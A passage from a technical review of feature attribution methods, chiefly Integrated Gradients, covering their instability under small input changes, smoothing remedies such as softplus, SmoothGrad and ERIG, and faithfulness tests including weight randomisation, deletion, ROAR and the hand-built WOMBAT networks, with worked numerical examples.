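They analyse the plain gradient and expect many of their negative results to carry over to any explanation that can be derived from it. IG cannot be derived from the plain gradient because it uses gradients from the whole path, so the table does not establish whether those results apply to IG. Their general conjecture, that a model with useful local explanations at every point must already be simple, would cover IG.

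As a remedy, they also suggest having the developer attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around x, not only at x. Without this attestation, or a guarantee that the model is simple, they find it hard to imagine current methods meeting the requirement for explanations in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

Limiting a model's rate of change does not by itself make every kind of attribution reliable. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports that unsatisfactory SHAP scores also occur for regression models with such a limit, and for infinitely differentiable models. Model C is a similar example for IG, since its slope never exceeds 4 in absolute value.

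Some practitioners object to the standard of proof. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the extreme demand "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many criticisms of existing methods, but mostly as guidance for research. This position reasonably supports treating a high attribution as a reason to test a feature, since a wrong hint wastes only some time, but it gives little support for telling a loan applicant to change something based on the attribution alone.

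### Gradients and small changes

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient is enough to answer both questions in the experiments. On a piecewise-linear network, it gives the change in output exactly as long as the input stays within its linear region. In model C the gradient is −2, and raising x to 1.1 lowers the output by exactly 0.2, as the gradient predicts.

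A correct gradient can give the wrong direction for the change in output if the input changes too much. The function x − 3ReLU(x − 1.05) has slope 1 at x = 1, but increasing x from 1 to 1.2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.75.

The theorem also doesn't cover SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around the input, because their values need not add up to the difference from a baseline. Both methods use points near x, which is the relevant region, but they reduce the behaviour there to one number per feature. If the output rises on one side of x and falls equally on the other, the average slope is zero, as it is for a flat function.

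### Matching the baseline to the question

Another reply is that IG is meant to divide up the difference from a baseline, which it does correctly in all three models, and not to predict what happens near x. Bilodeau and colleagues quote the original IG paper's claim that the method "can be used for accounting the contributions of each feature". That is true if a contribution means a share of the difference from the baseline, but a zero contribution in this sense does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

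*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also separates these questions. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change for the output to be different, and the paper's method divides up the difference in output between the actual input and a chosen alternative.

Ordinary IG can do the same if the path follows the change being considered. In the invented loan network, the approval score is ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3), with income in thousands. A 20-year-old who earns 30 has a score of 0. She plans to apply again next year, when she expects to earn 35. If the baseline is her present situation and the input is the planned one, the value inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2.3 and crosses zero at α ≈ 0.303. The gradient is (−1.7, 1) on the remaining 69.7% of the path.

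| Feature | Change | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 1 | −1.18 |
| Income | 5 | 3.48 |
| Total | | 2.30 |

The total is the true effect of her plan. The plain gradient at her present situation would have been (0, 0), because the ReLU is off there. The theorem doesn't rule out this conclusion, because the whole path lies inside the range of changes she is asking about. The division between age and income still depends on using the straight path, and the attributions don't measure the effect of any other plan.

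### Querying the model directly

One can find the total effect of the applicant's plan without gradients, by running the network on both inputs and subtracting the outputs. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then evaluating the model at the relevant inputs.

To determine whether the output depends on feature j near x, the test changes xⱼ at random within the range of interest and compares the outputs. If the feature has no effect there, no query will show a difference, so the specificity is 1. If it has an effect, the test misses it only when every query lands where the output is unchanged.

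Sharp, narrow spikes would be easy to miss, so a guarantee needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Let L be that limit, δ the size of the neighbourhood and ε the size of the variation worth detecting. With n queries, Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is the chance that a single query finds the variation. The constant factor depends on how one defines the variation and the neighbourhood. If the chance is 0.01, 100 queries give a sensitivity of 63% and 230 give 90%.

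The chance can be far smaller. In a case worked out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the formula gives a sensitivity of 88% with 20,000 queries, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 per query. Reaching 90% takes about 22,000 queries. Exact IG on the largest of the CIFAR-10 networks took fewer gradients than that. Those gradients gave the attributions for all 3,072 colour values of the image at once, whereas one has to repeat this test for each feature.

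On a piecewise-linear network, ExactLine can replace the random queries. One runs it on the line from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, holding the other inputs fixed, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with the distance in the aircraft network. The outputs at the breakpoints and the two ends then show with certainty whether the output is flat, rising or falling, without requiring a value for L.

A single pixel is rarely the right unit of attribution for an image. To test whether a classifier uses a watermark, one can compute Integrated Gradients along the line between a photograph with the watermark and the same photograph without it. The result applies only to that photograph and that way of removing the watermark.

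### From the model to the data

An attribution can describe the model's behaviour correctly without describing the world. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which would require assumptions about how the data arose. Raising the income on the application form changes the score the network computes, but this does not show that people with higher incomes repay more reliably.

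A good model can use a feature that has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG, SHAP, LIME and plain gradients among the methods that give importance to such features, known as suppressor variables. For example, suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and another measures only the noise. The best prediction of the signal is the first reading minus the second. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, the readings are 5 and 2, and IG with a zero baseline gives (5, −2). The second reading alone contains no information about the signal, but the model subtracts it to remove the noise. The attribution of −2 is therefore correct about the model, but it is not evidence that the second sensor detects the absence of the signal.

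Correlated features cause a related problem. If two features carry nearly the same information, training may produce a model that relies mainly on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when the two features have equal effects, every model that ranks one higher has a counterpart with the same loss that ranks them in the opposite order. In its simulations with equal effects, the order flipped at a rate near 50% regardless of the strength of the correlation. When the effects differed by 0.10, two versions of SHAP still had flip rates of 0.479 and 0.337. So even if the ranking is exactly right for each trained model, it does not show which feature matters more in the data.

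## How much attributions change when the input barely changes

An attribution can also change sharply when the model stays the same and the input barely moves. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with baseline (0, 0).

| Input | Output | Gradient along the path | Exact IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.99) |
| (0.99, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | undefined | undefined |

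Between the first two rows, each feature and the output change by 0.01, but the attribution to x₁ falls from 1 to 0. Neither row contains a numerical error. The ReLU is on along the whole first path, where the output is the small difference between two large contributions, and off along the whole second path.

At (1, 1), the whole path lies on a region boundary, so IG is undefined, as it was for max(x₁, x₂). Completeness doesn't determine the attributions, because (0, 0) and (1, −1) both sum to the output change of 0. The attributions that software returns depend on the slope it assigns to a ReLU at zero.

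Only the division of attribution between the two features is unstable. The sum of the two attributions barely changes, from 0.01 to 0, because completeness requires it to equal the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

### When IG jumps

Averaging along the path usually prevents such jumps. For ReLU(x − 1) with baseline 0, moving the input from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the gradient from 0 to 1. IG rises only from 0 to 0.01, because just the last 1% of the path lies beyond the breakpoint.

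IG can jump for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) because the function's boundary passes through the baseline, so the whole path changes sides at once when the input crosses it. The function has no bias, so IG equals gradient times input. In general, IG can jump only if part of the path lies inside a boundary. Each piece of a boundary is flat, so the baseline must then lie on the same plane as that piece.

Adding a bias removes the jump but not necessarily the problem. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − b) with b > 0, let d = x₁ − x₂. Once d exceeds b, the attribution to x₁ is

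x₁ × (1 − b/d).

With b = 0.001, this rises from 0 to 0.9x₁ as d goes from 0.001 to 0.01. With b = 0.5, raising d from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.02x₁. The size of the change depends on how close the boundary comes to the baseline.

A black baseline does lie on boundaries in many networks with max pooling, because the entries in a pooling window are equal at that baseline. As with min(x₁, x₂), a slight change in the input can then move all the credit from one entry to another. These entries usually come from neighbouring positions in the image, so the credit may not move far.

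### Shattered gradients

A deep network has many boundaries, and the stability of IG depends on how closely the gradients at nearby points are related. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that these gradients can be almost unrelated. They built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, because each ReLU that switches on adds one term to a sum and leaves the others unchanged. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, with almost no correlation between the gradients at neighboring points.

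The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, where a route counts only if every ReLU on it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs switches on half the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both, so half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. Over L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2^L of their active routes. When the weights are random, the contributions of different routes are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L. With ten layers, it is about 0.001.

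The correlation is much higher in residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its own input. For 100 such layers with batch normalisation, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's result by 0.1 before adding it.

These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Their formula also describes typical pairs of inputs rather than close neighbours. The evidence for close neighbours comes from the one-input experiment. Two points in the same linear region always have the same gradient, however deep the network is.

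Averaging the gradient along a path partly reduces this sensitivity. If the gradient behaved like 100 independent draws along the path, averaging would cut the noise to a tenth. The paths to two nearby inputs also start at the same baseline, and the distance between them grows in proportion to α, so they mostly cross the same regions at first and differ more near the end.

But averaging does not remove the noise completely, and neither does exact computation, which only removes the integration error.

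### Measured instability

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured the effect on trained networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly, and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the ranking came from plain gradients, IG or DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network. Two unrelated rankings of a 224 by 224 image would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels.

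Input changes chosen to disturb the attribution maps altered them far more than random changes did, without changing the predicted label. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

The pixel count exaggerates how much random changes alter the look of the maps, because credit that moves to a neighbouring pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly affected small patches. We would expect this if credit moved between nearby pixels while the total for each area stayed about the same. Some of the instability in IG may also be integration error, since they approximated the integral with 100 steps.

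They also point out that both maps can be right, because the gradient measures the network's sensitivity at a single input, and that sensitivity differs between the two inputs. The fragility is in the network, so a more accurate calculation would not remove it.

Someone can also deliberately alter a model so that its maps mislead. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

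### The explanation by curvature

For a smooth function, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The more sharply the function curves, the more the gradient changes. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for a single smooth unit, F = g(w · x), where every entry of the gradient changes by the relative amount

(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

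Suppose there are 10,000 features and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each feature moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions are random, most of the terms cancel and w · δ is typically about 0.01. Many tiny changes can therefore have a large combined effect when they are aligned with the weights, and their advantage over random changes grows with the number of features. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images more robust than the larger ImageNet images.

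However, the single unit cannot explain why the maps rearrange. All entries of its gradient change by the same factor, so neither the ranking of the features nor the normalised map used in the experiments changes. A rearrangement requires several units with different weights, whose slopes change by different factors.

In a ReLU network, H is zero wherever it exists, and the gradient changes only by jumping at the boundaries between linear regions. "Curvature" then loosely means how many boundaries a small step crosses and how large the jumps are. Myana and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation, citing Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) among others.

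### Smoother units and noisy copies

One remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve such as softplus,

ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β,

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The next table applies it to x₁ − x₂.

| β | Largest difference from ReLU | IG at (1, 0.99) | IG at (0.99, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.069 | (0.512, −0.507) | (0.483, −0.488) |
| 100 | 0.007 | (0.620, −0.614) | (0.376, −0.380) |
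| 1,000 | 0.0007 | (0.931, −0.921) | (0.069, −0.069) |
| ReLU | 0 | (1, −0.99) | (0, 0) |

With β = 10, the attribution to x₁ changes by only 0.03 between the two inputs. But the smooth function differs from the ReLU by up to 0.069, which is more than the output being explained (0.01). With β = 1,000, the two functions nearly agree, but most of the jump in the attribution returns.

If someone swaps in smooth units only to compute the explanation, the attributions therefore explain a slightly different function from the deployed network. Deploying the network with smooth units avoids this mismatch and need not lower accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with softplus, its accuracy stayed at 73%. But ExactLine no longer applies to such a network.

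*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks on MNIST directly to keep their gradient maps stable under perturbations chosen to change those maps. The maps became significantly more robust and accuracy changed little, though handwritten digits are an easy case.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, without changing the network. As Myana and colleagues note, this amounts to the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of F over the noise. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature gives a gradient of about (0.53, −0.53) at (1, 0.99) and (0.47, −0.47) at (0.99, 1). Without the noise, the gradients are (1, −1) and (0, 0). However, the average has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, and with 50 copies its standard error is 0.07, slightly more than the difference that remains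 between the two inputs.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Myana and colleagues proposed a different remedy, entropy-regularised IG (ERIG). Like IDGI, it divides the actual change in output at each step among the features, but it uses the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, so changes in the gradient have little effect on them. A small τ concentrates the credit on the features with the largest gradients. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 after testing values from 0.001 to 1,000.

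The stability test used 100 ImageNet images and made 50 small random changes to each. An image's score is the largest ratio, across those changes, of the relative change in the map to the relative change in the image. The table gives the results for four methods, and lower scores mean more stable maps. "Noisy copies" means IG averaged over 10 noisy copies with 20 steps each, while plain IG uses 200 steps. "Signed ERIG" multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient.

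| Network | IG | Noisy copies | ERIG | Signed ERIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 141.1 | 1.1 | 41.6 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 22.6 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 2.2 | 21.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 17.9 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 21.3 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 30.5 | 0.8 | 10.2 |

Noisy copies made IG more stable on the three transformers in the last rows and less stable on the other three networks. Sampling noise and integration error may explain some of the poor results, because so few copies and steps were used. A second measure uses the change in the map without dividing it by the map's size. On this measure, noisy copies helped on all six networks, lowering the score on ResNet101, for example, from 0.69 to 0.28.

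ERIG has by far the best scores. Its lead is even larger on the second measure, reaching four orders of magnitude over IG on some networks. That measure favours any method that produces small numbers, so the table is the fairer comparison.

Even there, part of ERIG's advantage comes from how it divides the credit. On ReLU(x₁ − x₂), it gives (0.005, 0.005) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 0) at (0.99, 1). These attributions are very stable, but they no longer show that x₂ lowered the output. ERIG also gives credit to features that don't affect the output, because its weights are never zero. If the input had a third feature with no effect, that feature would receive 26% of the credit at τ = 3, and x₁ and x₂ would receive 37% each.

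In the extreme case, a method could give every pixel an equal share of the output change. Its map would be as stable as the output but wouldn't show which pixels matter. Something like this seems to contribute to ERIG's scores, since restoring the signs removes most of its advantage over IG on EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, and makes it less stable than IG on ResNet101. Myana and colleagues warn that stability and low noise don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

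They also prove an upper limit on how far ERIG attributions can move when the input changes, and part of this limit is proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, which is not true of a ReLU network, so they apply the theorem to a copy of the network blurred with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Reducing σ can bring the copy as close to the original as one likes, but the limit on how fast its gradient changes grows in proportion to 1/σ. The guarantee therefore weakens as the copy becomes more accurate, just as the jump returned in the softplus table as β increased.

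## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. Stability and completeness are not evidence of faithfulness. IG satisfies completeness by construction, and a map that gave every pixel an equal share would be both complete and stable.

Attribution methods often disagree, so researchers need another way to judge attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network, researchers test attributions indirectly. They destroy what the network has learned, remove the features that rank highest, or build a network whose relevant features they know in advance.

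### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it learns in its weights, so a saliency map that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights cannot show what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test for this by computing a map for an image, randomising the weights, recomputing the map and measuring how similar the two maps are. They either randomise more and more layers until none of the training is left, or randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained. A companion test compares the original maps with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

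*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both methods had scored well on other tests.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports results for plain gradients and IG on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. The next table compares maps before and after randomisation, with scores averaged over 565 photographs. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps rank the pixels by importance, ignoring signs. Edge similarity compares the outlines visible in the maps. Both scores are near 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for identical ones.

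| Network | Rank correlation, gradient | Rank correlation, IG | Edge similarity, gradient | Edge similarity, IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.009 | 0.348 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.148 | 0.277 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.003 | 0.272 | 0.041 | 0.362 |

IG keeps more of its map than the gradient does on every network. (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were not completely random, because the experiment kept their trained normalisation layers.)

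The IG formula explains part of the difference. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate their test with the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient, (w₁, w₂), changes whenever the weights do. IG multiplies each weight by the feature's change from the baseline, and that change is the same for both networks. For example, with the input (4, 1) and a zero baseline, two sets of weights might give the following values.

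| Method | Trained weights (1, 2) | Random weights (−2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| IG | (4, 2) | (−8, 1) |

By absolute size, the gradient ranks x₂ first in the trained network and x₁ first in the random one. IG ranks x₁ first in both, because x₁ changed four times as much as x₂. But the attribution to x₁ changed sign, from 4 to −8, which a comparison that ignores signs doesn't detect.

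Sundararajan and Taly made this objection in a 2018 reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They traced IG's apparent insensitivity to the comparison itself, which ignored the signs of attributions and included background pixels. Those pixels match the black baseline, so they receive zero attribution from any network. After correcting for both problems, they found no correlation between the IG attributions of trained and random networks.

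Suppose the baseline is black, half the pixels in an image are black and the rest are equally bright, and the average gradients of the two networks are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The absolute IG values of the two networks then have a correlation of 0.47, even though their gradients are unrelated. The correlation falls to 0 if we keep the signs or leave out the black pixels. The IG correlations of 0.21 to 0.28 in the first table also come from absolute values and a black baseline, so they may be due more to the photographs than to any failure of IG to respond to the weights.

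This defence does not cover the many saliency maps that show only absolute values. Such maps partly reflect the brightness of the photograph, whichever network produced them. IG's signed attributions can therefore pass the test even when a map of their absolute values fails it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can produce the similarity by itself. For example, if every image shows a white digit on a uniform background, the digit is the only thing either network can respond to. A correct method would highlight the digit for both networks and therefore fail the test.

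The result also depends on how the maps are compared. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM, a common measure of image similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used, citing Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023). They showed that the structure of the image and the scale of the activations survive randomisation from the output downwards, which can keep similarity scores deceptively high. Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of the test that measures how much more complex a map becomes after randomisation, instead of comparing two maps.

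KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for patches of similar colour. On VGG-16, its maps had a rank correlation of 0.075 but an edge similarity of 0.868, which shows how far the two measures can diverge. The method finds the patches from the image alone, so their outlines stay in place even when their values change completely.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the backward computations that produce the maps. It describes each as a random walk from the output to the input, which stops early if it reaches a unit that is off. It measures the distance between the walks in the trained and the randomised network, from 0 for identical walks to 1 for walks with no route in common. On ViT-B/16, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest in the study, although its walks differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. Much of the change in the computation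 therefore did not reach the map. The paper rightly concludes that a change in the computation does not make the map adequate for debugging, since the user sees only the map.

A failed test is evidence against a map, unless the image itself explains the similarity. A pass is much weaker evidence for a map, because a program that drew new random noise for each network would also pass. Its maps would score close to 0 on every measure of similarity but contain no information about either network.

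### Removing the features that rank highest

The deletion test removes features in order of rank, and the insertion test adds them in that order. Both score the ranking by the area under the curve of the model's output. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. A ranking that was only noise would do badly on both tests.

*Playing the Network Backward* uses three deletion scores. Two replace about 1% of the pixel values at a time with the image's mean and average the class logit over roughly the first 5% or 20% of the replacements. The third removes 39-by-39-pixel patches in order of their total attribution and averages the logit over the whole removal. The table includes SmoothGrad and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. Lower scores are better, but they are comparable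 only within one network.

| Method | VGG-16, 5% | VGG-16, 20% | VGG-16, patches | ViT-B/16, 5% | ViT-B/16, 20% | ViT-B/16, patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 14.47 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 8.45 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| IG | 15.39 | 11.89 | 6.44 | 8.37 | 7.93 | 5.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.12 | 9.24 | 5.77 | 8.10 | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| LRP | 12.43 | 8.17 | 5.49 | 7.84 | 6.76 | 4.89 |

IG did worse than the plain gradient on VGG-16 when the test removed individual pixels, and slightly better on the transformer. SmoothGrad and LRP beat both on every score. The comparison did not include a random ranking, so it does not show how much better than chance any of these methods is.

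The set-up may put IG at a disadvantage. IG used a black baseline, while the test replaces pixels with the mean, so they represent a missing pixel differently. The test also ranks pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. For example, F = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ has an output of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), and its exact attributions with a zero baseline are (3, −4, 2). The largest in absolute value is that of x₂, so the test removes x₂ first, and setting it to zero raises the output to 5. This order scores poorly if a faster fall in output counts as better, even though all three attributions are correct.

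Computing IG more accurately may not improve its deletion scores. *Playing the Network Backward* tried IG with 20, 50, 100 and 300 steps on 50 validation images and kept the step count with the best scores. For VGG-16 this was 20, which came first on all three deletion scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur needed far more samples to get accurate values on much smaller networks, so 20 steps on VGG-16 probably left large errors. However, 50 images is a small sample, and the best step count for the transformer was 100.

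The most common objection is that the test feeds the network unnatural inputs. A photograph with scattered grey pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the logit may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the removed pixels mattered. IG has a similar weakness, since its path also passes through unfamiliar images. Removing larger patches or using blurred replacements makes the pictures look less artificial, but each choice changes what the test measures. This may help explain why, as Sarpong and Commey note, studies on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

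Even with natural replacements, a deletion test checks only the order of the features. The attributions (10, 1) and (1.1, 1) both rank x₁ first, so they produce the same curve, although the first gives x₁ ten times as much credit as x₂. A good score therefore doesn't show that the individual values are right. If removing the highest-ranked features has no more effect than removing random ones, the ranking doesn't identify what the output depends on under that kind of removal.

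### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) deals with unnatural inputs by training a new network on them. Its procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with grey pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean that useful information is gone.

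They found that after 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed at random, a new network still classified about 64% of the test images correctly, compared with 77% for the original photographs. Removing the pixels that plain gradients or IG ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which use the average squared gradient or the variance of the gradients across many noisy copies of the image, lowered accuracy more than random removal.

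This result counts against the idea that gradients and IG find the pixels that carry the most information about the class. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the retrained network is a different model and may use different pixels. Suppose two features are always equal and the original network uses only the first. The correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature. When ROAR removes that feature, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score.

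Removal can also add information. Suppose the attributions always highlight the left half of the image for cats and the right half for dogs. After removal, the new network can identify the class from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy would stay high even if the removed halves had contained everything useful in the photographs.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by input gradient and retrained two networks, one on images without the highest-ranked pixels and the other on images without the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the first network should lose more accuracy. It often did not when the gradients came from ordinary networks, but it did when they came from networks trained to withstand adversarial examples. The same method can therefore rank pixels well for one network and poorly for another.

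Another test used images in which the informative pixels were known. Each image had a handwritten digit in one block and an uninformative pattern in the other, and the digit could be in either position. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit. The retraining tests on natural photographs give less direct evidence, because nobody knows which pixels should have ranked highest.

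### Networks with a known answer

A network trained on data with planted features that determine the answer may learn to use something else. If an attribution misses the planted features, either the method has failed or the network has found a shortcut. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *WOMBAT* by setting all the weights by hand.

WOMBAT consists of 14 graph networks, each of which detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule. The input gives each atom's element and number of attached hydrogens, and the type of each bond. An atom sends a signal to its neighbour only if both atoms and the bond between them have the right properties, because the network multiplies three ReLU outputs, one for each condition. After several rounds of signals, a final step checks whether any atom has met every condition. Matuszek and colleagues tested the networks on millions of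 molecules from the PubChem database, including many that lacked the pattern but contained similar structures, and found no mistakes.

The relevant atoms are those in any copy of the pattern, including neighbours that the pattern requires. For each molecule that contains the pattern, the benchmark computes the probability that a random relevant atom ranks above a random irrelevant one. A score of 1 means every relevant atom ranks above every irrelevant one.

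The final step has two versions. One takes the maximum over all atoms, so when a molecule contains several copies of the pattern, the gradient reaches only one of them. The other combines the atoms with products and returns exactly 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. Saturation makes plain gradients and gradient times input fail on this second version. IG did much better there and came closest of the seven methods to consistently perfect rankings. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for graph networks, mostly did no better than chance.

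IG still failed on about 15% of the molecules for one pattern and on two molecules for another. In one of those two molecules, IG gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than the nitrogen group inside it. To test whether the carbon affected the prediction, Matuszek and colleagues scaled its features from zero to their actual values while leaving the other atoms unchanged, and the output stayed constant throughout. But IG scales all the atoms together, and partway along its path the pattern is barely strong enough to register. At that point, the carbon strengthens a signal inside the network and briefly has a positive gradient, which IG adds to the carbon's total.

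A function with two features shows the same effect. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)),

where each feature is 1 if an atom is present and 0 if it is absent.

| x₁ | x₂ | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every combination of atoms, the output equals x₁, so x₂ makes no difference. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), however, F is 0 until α = 1/3, rises to 1 at α = 2/3 and then stays flat. The gradient on the middle third is (2, 1), so IG gives (2/3, 1/3). These values are exact, so better numerical integration cannot remove the credit to x₂. The simpler function G = x₁ has the same outputs on those combinations, but its IG attribution is (1, 0).

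Adding more redundant atoms spreads the credit further. With ten of them, the function

min(1, ReLU(11x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ − 10))

still equals x₁ whenever every feature is 0 or 1. At the input where all the atoms are present, IG gives x₁ only 52% of the credit and divides the other 48% among ten atoms that never affect the answer.

Matuszek and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. For one of the patterns, they built a second network that also performs redundant computations involving neighbouring atoms. It makes the same predictions as the original network on real molecules. IG ranks the atoms perfectly on the original network, but on the redundant one it spreads credit across the molecule to atoms outside the pattern.

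One can defend IG here because the two networks compute different functions. In the small example, F(0.5, 1) is 1 and G(0.5, 1) is 0.5, so implementation invariance does not require equal attributions. IG correctly divides the change in output along a path through half-present atoms. But molecules do not contain half-present atoms, and a chemist who asks which atoms determined the prediction is not asking how the network would respond to them.

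The networks in WOMBAT were built to be analysed, and their multiplications make them unusual. Matuszek and colleagues stress that the benchmark shows why a failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. They also warn against using it to rank methods.

### Models that agree on all the data

Redundant computation is not the only way for two models to agree on the data and receive different attributions. It can happen even with linear models. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a forecaster that sees two successive readings, x₁ and x₂, and predicts the next one. In the main example, the second reading is always δ times the first, so all the data lie on the line x₂ = δx₁. Two models are

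f₁ = βx₂ and f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The bracket in f₃ is zero at every point on the line, so the two models always make the same forecast. For comparison, the study includes a third model, f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, in a setting where noise keeps x₂ from being an exact multiple of x₁. This model does use x₁ in its forecasts. The table gives the overall attribution to x₁ from three gradient methods.

| Model | Expected | Gradient | IG | SmoothGrad |
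| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f₂ | Not 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All three methods distinguish f₁ from f₂, but they also credit x₁ in f₃, which equals f₁ on all the data. A version of IG for time series gave the same values as IG. KernelSHAP also gave x₁ a score of 0.20 in f₃, so the problem is not specific to gradients.

The attributions for a single input show the cause, for example when β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1).

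| Model | Gradient | IG | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ = x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| f₃ = 1.5x₂ − 0.25x₁ | (−0.25, 1.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 |

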